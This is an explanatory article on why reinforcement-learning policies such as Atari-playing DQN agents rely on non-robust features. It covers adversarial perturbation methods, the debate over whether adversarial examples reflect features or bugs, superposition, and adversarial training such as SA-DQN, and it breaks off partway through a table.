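# Non-robust features in reinforcement learning policies: adversarial training, detection and the role of training environments

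## What is a non-robust feature, and when does a policy rely on one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. In many systems, a neural network picks the actions from raw images, and a change to the image too small for a person to notice can make it act badly. One explanation is that the network relies on non-robust features, which are patterns in the input that help with the task but that a tiny, well-chosen change can erase or reverse. The main attempted remedy is adversarial training, which exposes the network to such changes while it learns. Researchers still dispute how well this works and how much of this weakness comes from the training environment. Most of the direct evidence comes from a handful of Atari video games.

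### An agent that plays Pong

In Pong, two paddles bat a ball across the screen, and a player wins a point when the opponent misses. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained neural networks to play seven Atari games, including Pong, using only the screen images and the score.

The *agent* is the program that plays. At each step it receives an *observation*. Mnih and colleagues turned the colour screen into shades of grey, reduced it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacked the last four frames, since a single frame shows where the ball is but not where it is heading. The agent then takes an action (paddle up, paddle down, or nothing) and receives a *reward*, here +1 for a point won and −1 for a point lost. The *policy* is the rule that leads from observation to action. Its aim is a high *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting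 for less:

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

Here $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$, $T$ is the step at which the game ends, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1.

A *Q-value* is the expected return from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which the Q-value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted Q-value of the best action in the next situation $s'$.

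$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

A deep Q-network, or DQN, takes the stack of frames as input and outputs its current estimate of each action's Q-value. The policy takes the action with the highest estimate. To train the network, Mnih and colleagues let it play and stored each step (observation, action, reward, next observation) in a memory of the last million frames. They repeatedly drew 32 stored steps at random, used the network's own estimates to compute a target for each step from the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and adjusted the weights to shrink the squared difference between that target and the estimate for the action taken. The agent moved entirely at random at first, and the share of random moves fell to a tenth over the first million frames. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the architecture and procedure were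 the same for every game, though a network trained on one game could not play another well.

Any pattern in the 84 × 84 × 4 numbers that helps the network predict the future score will reduce the training error, whether or not a person would recognise it. The training data has no labels for objects such as the ball.

### Useful features and robust features

The standard definitions come from image classification, where every training image has a correct label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, considered a task with two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. For them a *feature* is any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A measure of how furry the image looks is a feature, and so is a weighted sum of pixels that means nothing to anyone. The feature is *useful* if it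 correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, y \cdot f(x) \,\right] \geq \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is *robustly useful* if the correlation survives the worst change that an adversary may make:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, \inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta) \,\right] \geq \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

(This $\gamma$ is not the discount factor.) The set $\Delta(x)$ contains the allowed changes, typically all those that shift each pixel's value by at most a perturbation radius $\epsilon$. For each image, the infimum selects the most damaging change. A *useful, non-robust feature* meets the first condition with $\rho$ clearly above zero and fails the second even for $\gamma = 0$. It points towards the right label on ordinary images but, on average, towards the wrong one under attack. Robustness depends on the radius, so a feature can be robust at a radius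 of one grey level and non-robust at eight.

For a feature that is a weighted sum of pixels with weight vector $a$, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out the second quantity exactly:

$$\text{robust usefulness} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, y f(x) \,\right] - \epsilon\, \frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

The adversary subtracts a fixed penalty from the ordinary correlation. If the adversary's limit applies to each pixel separately, $\|a\|_*$ is the sum of the absolute weights, and $\|a\|_\Sigma$ measures how much the weighted sum varies from image to image. The penalty is largest for features that spread over many pixels but vary little in natural data.

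Standard training does not account for the penalty. As Ilyas and colleagues point out, using any useful feature lowers the usual loss, whether or not the feature is robust.

### What changes for a policy

These definitions are hard to apply to Pong because they depend on a label $y$, and a Pong frame has no correct label. While the ball travels away from the paddle, moving up, moving down and waiting may all lead to the same rally, so an attack that changes the agent's action doesn't necessarily lower its score.

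Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, deals with this by measuring harm through lost return. ("MDP" stands for Markov decision process, the formal name for a task of this kind.) Let $\bar{R}(u)$ stand for a policy's expected return when an experimenter adds the same change $u$ to every observation, so that $\bar{R}(0)$ is the expected return in undisturbed play. A direction $v$ in the space of observations is a *sensitive direction* for the policy (the paper's term is "high-sensitivity direction") if there is some $\epsilon > 0$ such that adding $\epsilon v$ to every observation cuts the expected return sharply,

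$$\bar{R}(\epsilon v) \ll \bar{R}(0)$$

while a step of the same length in a random direction $r$ leaves it about where it was:

$$\bar{R}(\epsilon r) \approx \bar{R}(0)$$

The random direction is the control. Without it the definition would also cover a policy that falls apart under any disturbance of that size, which would reveal nothing about $v$ in particular. The definition sets no numerical thresholds for "sharply" or "about", so in practice much depends on how the experimenter reports the losses. Korkmaz puts them on a common scale:

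$$\text{Impact} = \frac{\text{Score}_{\max} - \text{Score}_{\text{set}}}{\text{Score}_{\max} - \text{Score}_{\min}}$$

$\text{Score}_{\max}$ is the agent's score in undisturbed play, $\text{Score}_{\text{set}}$ is its score under the perturbation, and $\text{Score}_{\min}$ is its score when it takes the worst available action at every step. If an agent normally wins at Pong by 21 points and could at worst lose by 21, a perturbation that brings it down to a draw has an impact of 0.5.

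In the 2022 experiments, Korkmaz chose the length of the step so that random Gaussian noise of that length had little impact, between 0.03 and 0.08 across six games, averaged over ten episodes. Results from JamesBond show why return is the better measure. Korkmaz computed a new perturbation for every frame, aimed at the nearest point where the agent's action would switch. With one of the two methods tried, the impact was 0.04, no more than that of noise. In Pong, the same procedure had an impact of 1.0.

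### How to compute a perturbation

The cheapest method is the gradient-sign step, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes the gradient of the training loss $J$ with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign for each pixel, and moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\eta = \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

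where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. A policy has no label to put in for $y$, so Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, used the agent's own preferred action, on the assumption that a trained agent usually prefers a good one. A DQN needs a further adjustment. Because it always takes the action with the largest Q-value, its choice stays constant under almost any infinitesimal change of the input, and the gradient is zero. Huang and colleagues got round this by converting the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax function, only for computing the attack.

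One large step can overshoot, since the gradient holds only near the starting point. The iterated form takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and after each one projects the result back into the allowed radius (the operator $\Pi$):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied this method, called projected gradient descent (PGD), from random starting points inside the radius. They restarted it 100,000 times for each of a few test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came from image classifiers. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark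 attack.

Minimum-distance methods turn the problem round and look for the smallest change that achieves a given effect. The Carlini–Wagner method, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced, minimises

$$\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$$

where $f$ is a function (unrelated to the features above) that drops to zero or below exactly when the network gives the output the attacker wants. The constant $c$ sets the balance between a small change and a successful one, and a binary search finds the smallest value that still succeeds. With a policy, the method looks for the nearest observation at which the agent takes a non-optimal action.

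The elastic-net method of Chen, Sharma and colleagues (*EAD*, 2017) takes the squared-distance version of that objective and adds a penalty $\beta\|\delta\|_1$ on the summed absolute pixel changes. After each gradient step, the algorithm resets any pixel that has moved by $\beta$ or less to its original value and moves the others back toward theirs by $\beta$, which makes the perturbation sparser. Setting $\beta = 0$ recovers Carlini–Wagner. Korkmaz uses both methods but keeps only the direction of each perturbation and rescales it to the fixed length at which random noise is harmless.

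### A linear example

Simple arithmetic mostly explains why two changes of the same size can have such different effects. Suppose a policy receives a single frame of 84 × 84 = 7,056 pixels, each between 0 and 1, and chooses between up and down. The gap between the two actions' values is a weighted sum of the pixels, with every weight equal to 0.01 or −0.01. On the current frame, the gap is 0.2 in favour of up.

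Now change every pixel by 1/255, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. If each change has the sign that lowers the gap, all the contributions add up:

$$7{,}056 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.28$$

The gap falls from 0.2 to about −0.08 and the paddle goes down. If a coin toss decides each sign instead, most contributions cancel, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of pixels:

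$$\sqrt{7{,}056} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} = 84 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.003$$

The gap stays at roughly 0.2. A random change would have to fall about 60 standard deviations from its mean to flip the action. Yet the two perturbations are the same size by both common measures, largest pixel change and Euclidean length.

| Change of 1/255 per pixel | Typical shift in the gap | Gap afterwards (from 0.2) | Action |
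|---|---|---|---|
| Signs aligned with the weights | 0.28 | about −0.08 | flips to down |
| Random signs | 0.003 | about 0.2 | stays up |

Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument in 2014. With $n$ inputs and an average weight of size $m$, the aligned shift is $\epsilon m n$, which grows with $n$ while the largest pixel change stays fixed. A real DQN input has four frames, or 28,224 numbers, so with the same weights a change of 0.001 per pixel, a quarter of a grey level, would move the gap by 0.28. The arithmetic also matches Goh's penalty. If the weighted sum has variance 1 and correlates with a label at 0.2, an adversary with radius 1/255 pushes the correlation on the single frame down to −0.08. The weighted sum is then a useful, non-robust feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues.

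Korkmaz proves a version for linear policies with several actions. Each action $a$ has a weight vector $w_a$, its score is the inner product of $w_a$ with the observation, and the policy takes the action with the highest score. Suppose some action $b$ yields no reward in many states where another action would. If the weight vectors are not too similar, pushing observations along $w_b$ raises $b$'s score faster than any other action's, so a long enough push makes the agent choose $b$ in every state. A random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to every weight vector, so pushing along it changes almost nothing. The proof assumes that the best action's lead over the others stays within fixed bounds as the dimension grows.

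It is less certain how far this applies to deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how often image classifiers switch between linear pieces along a line, and found significantly more switches along the gradient-sign direction than along random ones. That contradicts the idea that networks fail because they are linear around each input. However, the near-perpendicularity of random directions doesn't depend on linearity. Korkmaz calls it only plausible that the general phenomenon extends to deep policies, so the case for that has to rest on experiments.

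### The 2017 attacks on Atari agents

Two groups ran such experiments at about the same time. Huang and colleagues attacked agents trained to play Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders with three different algorithms, including DQN. In many cases a gradient-sign change of 0.001 per pixel cut the score by half or more, even though the altered frame is identical to the original once stored as an 8-bit image. Agents trained with all three algorithms were vulnerable, and DQN agents were the most susceptible. When Huang and colleagues limited the total change instead of the change per pixel, the best attack on one Pong frame added a fake ball below the real one. This attack does not seem to exploit a pattern that is meaningless to people, since a Pong player should be watching the ball. Perturbations computed on one agent also harmed the performance of others trained on the same game,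 though less.

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, compared random noise with gradient-sign perturbations on a Pong agent trained with the A3C algorithm. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel had little effect and noise of up to 0.05 did severe damage, while gradient-sign perturbations succeeded at 0.001 and 0.005. Perturbing only every tenth frame was a weak attack, but computing a perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the frames between worked as well as computing a new one each time. A perturbation computed for one observation therefore remained harmful on the next nine. This is modest evidence because successive Pong frames look much alike, but it is an early hint that the weakness is not specific to a single frame.

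Attacks that perturbed frames only when the agent's own value estimate was high were much more effective than blind attacks, although both perturbed a similar number of frames per episode (120 and 125, respectively). Image classifiers have no equivalent of this, because their mistakes don't accumulate over a game. The benchmark library *RoAd-RL* (2026) credits Huang and colleagues with the first systematic demonstration of the problem, and also lists later attacks that tamper with the reward or the environment.

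### Sensitivity to a direction and use of a feature

All these attacks show that policies are sensitive, but saying that a policy *relies on a non-robust feature* is a stronger claim. It means that the pattern carries information about which action earns more reward in the training environment, and that the policy's choices depend on that pattern. Finding a sensitive direction is evidence only of the dependence, because the return could also collapse under a perturbation along a direction that never carried useful information.

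Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed an example of a classifier that is fragile without relying on non-robust features. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can separate the images by brightness and withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. But when a standard deep network was trained until it fitted the wrong labels too, a change of 0.01 flipped its prediction on nearly every test image. Nakkiran argues that this data contains no non-robust feature to learn, by any reasonable definition. The fragility came from overfitting, and stopping the training early gave a robust classifier. The targets in Q-learning are also noisy estimates, so something similar could happen in a DQN, though Nakkiran did not test one.

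Nakkiran also constructed perturbations for ordinary photographs that fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained one only 0.8% of the time. Standard PGD perturbations fooled the freshly trained network 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran's perturbations therefore exploited a quirk of the attacked network. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing the quirks would not remove those examples.

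Even the formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature includes some features that shouldn't count. Goh showed that mixing a useful, robust feature with a useless, non-robust one can produce a feature that meets the definition. A Pong policy that tracked the ball properly but had also learned to respond to an irrelevant pixel pattern would fit this description. Ilyas and colleagues accept the point but say that their experiments rule out such mixtures as the explanation of their results.

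To argue that a policy uses a feature, and isn't only sensitive to changes in its observations, Korkmaz looks at which actions the agent switches to. When Korkmaz pushed CrazyClimber observations along a single direction, 71% of the changed actions switched to the same action; in JamesBond the figure was 35%. Korkmaz takes a consistent shift across many states as evidence that the direction corresponds to a feature the policy uses to decide on that action. The lack of a consistent shift would be weak evidence against such use, since a policy can respond to the same feature with different actions in different situations.

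This is reasonable evidence of dependence, but it doesn't show that the feature is useful. In the linear case, pushing along $w_b$ moves every state towards action $b$, even though the weights could be left over from the network's random initialisation. Korkmaz found that many of these directions also harm performance in other games, which makes a quirk of one network less likely but doesn't measure usefulness. Ilyas and colleagues tested usefulness for classifiers by training new networks on images in which only non-robust features predicted the label. The equivalent for Pong would be to show that the pattern predicts which action earns more reward in undisturbed play, and Korkmaz's 2022 experiments include no such test.

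## Why do neural networks learn non-robust features?

Most explanations of non-robust features come from research on image classifiers and on networks small enough to analyze in detail. Some researchers attribute these features to the training data, others to how gradient descent builds up the weights, and others to networks representing more features than they have units. Depending on the explanation, adversarial training might reduce a network's reliance on fragile patterns, clean up its existing features, or make it drop some of them.

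### Two rebuilt training sets

The argument that networks learn non-robust features because of the data rests on two experiments by Ilyas and colleagues. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, and allowed the adversary to change an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over the 3,072 values in an image shifts each value by a little over two grey levels.

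In the first experiment they built a training set that keeps only the features an adversarially trained network uses:

1. Train a classifier adversarially.
2. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, record $g(x)$, the activations in the last layer before the output. The output depends on the image only through these numbers.
3. Pick another training image at random and adjust its pixels by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, to bring its activations close to $g(x)$:

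$$\min_{x_r} \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$$

4. Store the adjusted image $x_r$ with the label $y$.

The starting image was random, so whatever remains of it has no systematic relation to $y$. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on this set in the standard way and tested it on ordinary photographs. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard classifier in step 1.

| Training | Accuracy, no perturbation | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 |
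|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, set built from the adversarially trained network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, set built from the standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

A network trained on the first rebuilt set with standard training, without adversarial perturbations, gets 21.85% of the test images right at a radius of 0.5. So changing the data alone gives some robustness, though far less than adversarial training does.

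The second experiment tests whether a network can learn from non-robust features alone. Ilyas and colleagues took an image, say of a dog, picked a class at random, say cat, and ran 100 steps of PGD within the radius of 0.5 to make a standard network classify the image as a cat. They then labelled it "cat". To a person, the resulting training set looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels, but a new network trained on it scored 63.3% on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, where guessing would score 10%.

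The perturbations might add a little robust information about the new class. Goh measured this leakage and found that it can account for a small amount of accuracy. To control for this, Ilyas and colleagues also ran a version in which every image of one class gets the same new label. If all dogs are labelled "cat", a network that learns the visible shape of a dog will call real dogs cats, so relying on robust features lowers test accuracy. The network still classified 43.7% of test images correctly.

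That score is hard to explain unless the perturbations contain patterns that also correlate with the correct class in ordinary photographs. But the experiment doesn't measure how much of a normal network's 95% comes from such patterns, because a network that can use both robust and non-robust features may rely on them in different proportions.

The finding holds for medical images as well as CIFAR-10. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random relabelling on five medical image tasks. Networks trained on non-robust features alone scored 59.24% on PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on a pneumonia task, where guessing gives 50%. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary PathMNIST images from 88.55% to 76.08% but raised it on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted ones from 24.89% to 45.78%.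 Non-robust features therefore helped as long as the test images resembled the training images. Even then they may not always help, since *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a set of unmodified test images on which adversarially trained models do better than standard ones.

### What adversarial training does to a fragile direction

If the data are the cause, adversarial training should work by making fragile patterns unprofitable. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a case simple enough to solve. Two classes form Gaussian clouds with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma_*$, and the classifier takes the sign of $x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance it has learned. A direction in which the data vary little gets a large weight, because even a small shift along it is informative. An adversary can produce the same small shift cheaply. Adversarial training leaves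 the learned mean alone and replaces the covariance with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma_*^2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ gets smaller as the perturbation radius grows. Take two directions with equal means and variances of 1 and 0.01. Standard training gives the second direction 100 times the weight of the first. With $\lambda = 10$, the formula brings the ratio down to about 9. The classifier still uses the fragile direction, only much less.

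Work on real classifiers also suggests that adversarial training reduces the dependence on non-robust features without ending it. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained four more copies of each attacked network from different random starting weights and compared the copies' average output before and after a perturbation. If the output changes about as much as it would between two real images of different classes, they conclude that the perturbation has altered a feature of the data. If the output barely changes, they conclude that the perturbation has exploited a blind spot specific to the attacked network, which they call an adversarial bug. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, many successful small perturbations were bugs, while larger ones mostly altered features. Adversarial training protected against the bugs and raised the radius needed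 to alter features to about 32/255 per pixel, the size at which the trained robustness broke down.

Whether a feature counts as removed therefore depends on the radius of the test. Crawford and colleagues' method would be harder to apply to policies because it assumes that repeated training runs produce similar networks. They warn that this may fail when performance varies a lot between runs, as it often does in reinforcement learning.

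### Useful for what?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, accept that non-robust features help a classifier but doubt that they capture anything essential about the images. A meaningless mark stamped on every cat photograph would also help a classifier. They therefore set a stricter test, which requires a feature to be useful under several learning methods.

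Li and colleagues built robust and non-robust training sets using the matching procedure from the first experiment, and trained networks on each in four ways. One was ordinary supervised learning, which uses labels. The other three use no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove added noise. They then trained a simple linear classifier on each network's internal activations, divided its accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reaches with the original images, and took the lowest of the four ratios.

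On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio was 0.791 for the robust set and 0.307 for the non-robust set. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has more classes, the lowest ratios were 0.672 and 0.134, although the non-robust set kept 0.645 of its usefulness under supervised learning. Adversarial perturbations likewise transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures but poorly between learning methods, even when the architecture was the same.

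Li and colleagues also challenge the claim that training on robust data makes networks robust. They used AutoAttack, a combination of attacks that is harder to withstand than PGD alone. With a Euclidean radius of 0.5, supervised training on a robust set gave 18.93% accuracy, close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues had reported. But when they compared learning methods on robust sets built for a per-pixel limit of 4/255, accuracy was 3.52% for supervised learning and 0.23% for contrastive learning. The original result roughly holds in its own setting but does not extend far beyond it. Crawford and colleagues offer a reason, which is that the supposedly robust sets still contain non-robust features by their measure.

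The two groups mean different things by "useful". The narrower meaning is the relevant one for a policy, because Q-learning reinforces any pattern that helps predict the return. However, the results of Li and colleagues call into question whether fragile features found in supervised classifiers resemble those in networks trained on reward. None of their four methods involved training on reward.

### Fragments of larger patterns

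Non-robust features may be parts of recognisable patterns, even though they look like noise when an attack isolates them. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, propose that many of them respond to small, predictive pieces of larger patterns, such as a cat's whiskers. They describe the robust and non-robust features as *entangled*. Non-robust features could instead respond to accidents of the dataset that are unrelated to the visible object.

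To tell these apart, Springer and colleagues combined two constructions from Ilyas and colleagues. They trained networks on relabelled images, where only non-robust features should help, and tested them on images rebuilt from an adversarially trained network, where only robust features should help. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should do no better than chance. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, they scored 21% to 23% with random relabelling but only 11% to 14% with the fixed relabelling rule, which controls for leakage. The margin was wider on a nine-class version of ImageNet, at 22% to 24% against a chance level of 11%. Springer and colleagues regard the fixed-rule scores as a lower bound, since learning the robust features in those training sets leads networks towards wrong answers.

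The argument depends on the rebuilt test images being free of non-robust features. If some remain, as Crawford and colleagues later found for sets built in this way, a network could beat chance without any entanglement. A separate finding from Springer and colleagues avoids this problem. They report that perturbations computed on adversarially trained classifiers transfer to other networks more effectively than those computed on standard ones. That makes sense if the standard networks respond to pieces of the same patterns. If so, adversarial training would have to shift a network's response from fragments of a pattern to the whole pattern, rather than just remove a separate set of bad features.

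### What gradient descent leaves in the weights

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, put the fault in the training process. They study a mathematical model in which each image combines a few hidden components out of a large number $d$:

$$x = \mathbf{M}z + \xi$$

The columns of $\mathbf{M}$ are the components, $z$ gives their strengths (nearly all zero in any one image) and $\xi$ is noise. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the strengths. A two-layer network learns this task by gradient descent. Each step adds to the weights a direction that correlates with the label on average over the data. Most of a neuron's weight ends up on sensible features, but a small part spreads over nearly all the components. Allen-Zhu and Li call this part a *dense mixture*.

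The mixture does little on ordinary images and a lot under attack. Suppose that it gives a neuron an extra weight of size $c$ on each of 10,000 components. An ordinary image of length about 1 contains only a few of them, with mixed signs, so the mixture contributes roughly $c$ to the neuron's input. A perturbation of length 0.1 along the mixture changes all 10,000 components slightly and contributes

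$$0.1 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} \times c = 10c$$

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that in their model, standard training gives almost perfect accuracy on ordinary data and almost none under small perturbations. This happens even with unlimited data, so the cause is not overfitting as in Nakkiran's example. An accurate and robust network exists and would also minimise the standard loss, but gradient descent doesn't find it. They also prove that adversarial training with a simple gradient attack finds a network that withstands every perturbation of the same radius.

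According to their principle of *feature purification*, adversarial training mostly cleans the dense mixture out of existing features rather than learning new features or removing old ones. In support, they compared neurons before and after adversarial training on CIFAR-10. For most neurons, the two weight vectors had a cosine similarity of around 0.8 or higher, while accuracy under attack in one network rose from 0% to over 42%. The comparison somewhat favours their view because adversarial training started from the weights from standard training. A network that starts from random weights may not end up so close.

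### More features than dimensions

A more recent explanation concerns how a network stores its features. It assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other, but if most features are absent from most inputs, it can represent many more than 20 features by letting their directions overlap. This is called *superposition*. It causes *interference*, which means that when one feature is active, the layer's readings of overlapping features also change.

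Suppose 100 features share 20 units as evenly as the geometry allows. Any two directions then overlap by about 0.2 in typical size. Changing one feature by 0.01 shifts the reading of another by only 0.002, but an adversary can change all 99 others by 0.01, each with the sign that does harm:

$$99 \times 0.2 \times 0.01 \approx 0.2$$

The perturbation has a length of about 0.1. A perturbation of the same length applied directly to the target feature would have changed its reading by only 0.1. Ordinary inputs rarely contain so many features at once, and networks can learn negative biases that suppress the small interference these inputs cause.

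Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in a toy network of exactly that size. It compresses 100 input features $x$ into 20 hidden units and tries to rebuild them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

The loss is the squared difference between $x'$ and $x$. A represented feature has a column in $W$ of length close to 1, so the sum of the squared weights divided by 20 gives the number of features per hidden unit. Gorton and Lewis varied how often features were absent. Rarer features led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to perturbations of a tenth of the average input length. In one marked exception, the network arranged its features in opposite pairs and vulnerability dropped.

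They then trained new networks on an equal mix of clean and perturbed inputs. These networks represented fewer features per unit, and of the networks they compared in detail, the adversarially trained one had about half as much interference as the standard one. So in the toy model, more superposition makes a network more fragile, and adversarial training reduces superposition.

For real networks the evidence is indirect. Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, adversarially trained with different radii. On each version they trained *sparse autoencoders*, which approximate a layer's activations using a small number of active features. The autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust networks, as expected if those networks contained fewer overlapping features. But the error is only a proxy for superposition, and Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition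 in ResNet18 to measure the effect on robustness.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, show more precisely how attacks exploit the overlap between features. They calculated the most damaging perturbation to a small classifier with more classes than hidden units, using only its weights. PGD found perturbations in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When they gave the network as many hidden units as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but they do not conclude that it causes the vulnerability in every vulnerable network.

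Stevinson and colleagues also link fragility to the training data. When input features occurred independently, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another. When features were strongly correlated, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred. Correlations in the training data can thus determine which perturbations work. Regularities in a game might similarly shape a policy's weaknesses, though the researchers tested only classifiers.

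Adversarial training doesn't always reduce the number of features in larger networks. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) estimated this number from how evenly a sparse autoencoder's activity spreads over its features. In small networks with only two classes to separate, adversarial training raised the estimate, at most doubling it. With ten classes, the estimate could fall by up to 60%. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number of features fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the late layers.

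This conflicts with a simple reading of Gorton and Lewis's ResNet18 result, although the two results come from different datasets and measures, and both depend on autoencoders. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds defensive features, while one short of capacity prunes features. It is not clear from either study which case would apply to a game-playing policy.

### Weak features, planted by hand

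None of these measurements shows *which* features adversarial training removes. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, addressed this by deciding in advance which features would be non-robust. The network was again the toy model with 100 features and 20 hidden units. Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 randomly chosen features by 6.0 to represent robust features, and the values of the other 70 by 0.2 to represent non-robust ones. A feature counted as dropped if the length of its weight column was below 0.01.

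Adversarial training dropped the 70 weak features and no others at each of the four sparsity levels tested. Standard training dropped no features at the two highest levels. Elimadi argues that a fragile feature adds to the loss whenever an attack alters it and interferes with the network's reading of other features, so a network does better under attack without it.

The result is clean partly because of the numbers chosen. The adversary's radius was a tenth of the average input length, which comes almost entirely from the strong features. At the highest sparsity level, an input has about three active strong features with values near 5.7, so the radius is a little under 1. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, and the seven or so active in a typical input have a combined length of about 0.5, so the adversary can erase all of them without using its full radius. Weak features also matter little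 to the loss, since the same proportional error adds only 1/900 as much for a weak feature as for a strong one. Elimadi notes that the outcome can be sensitive to the ratio of the two amplitudes.

Another limit is that the toy network reconstructs its input, so each feature is its own target and there is no label or reward for it to predict. "Non-robust" here means faint, whereas for Ilyas and colleagues it means that a small perturbation can reverse what a pattern indicates. Elimadi calls the setup an approximation and leaves tests on real models to future work.

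Even so, the experiment gives the simplest account of what adversarial training might do. That account conflicts with feature purification, in which the old features survive in cleaner form. If the toy result carried over to reinforcement learning, an adversarially trained agent should have few fragile features left, at least within the radius used in training. But Korkmaz's studies of adversarially trained Atari policies find fragile features in them.

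## How does adversarial training of a policy work?

Some of the policies that Korkmaz studied came from SA-DQN, a form of Q-learning with an added penalty for actions that a small perturbation could change. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) developed it in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* because the more obvious method, attacking the agent during training and letting it learn from the perturbed frames, did not work. When they attacked half of the frames, the Pong agent won by only 10 points on average in ordinary play and still lost by the full 21 under attack. SA-DQN and its successors either change the network's loss or train an adversary alongside the agent.

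### An adversary that changes only the observation

Zhang and colleagues model the problem as a *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. At each step, an adversary shows the agent an observation $\nu(s)$ from an allowed set $B(s)$ in place of the true state $s$. The agent chooses an action based on $\nu(s)$, but the game continues from $s$. In their Atari experiments, $B(s)$ contains every frame in which each pixel is within 1/255, or one grey level, of its true value. Because the adversary can change only what the agent observes, it can lower the score only by misleading the agent.

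A fixed policy always has a strongest adversary, but there may be no best policy against such adversaries. Zhang and colleagues show this with an example that has three states and two actions, "stay" and "move on" to the next state in a circle. The agent gets a reward of 1 for leaving state 1 and for staying in state 2 or 3. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted return of 100. The adversary may show the agent any of the three states.

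| Policy | Return from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
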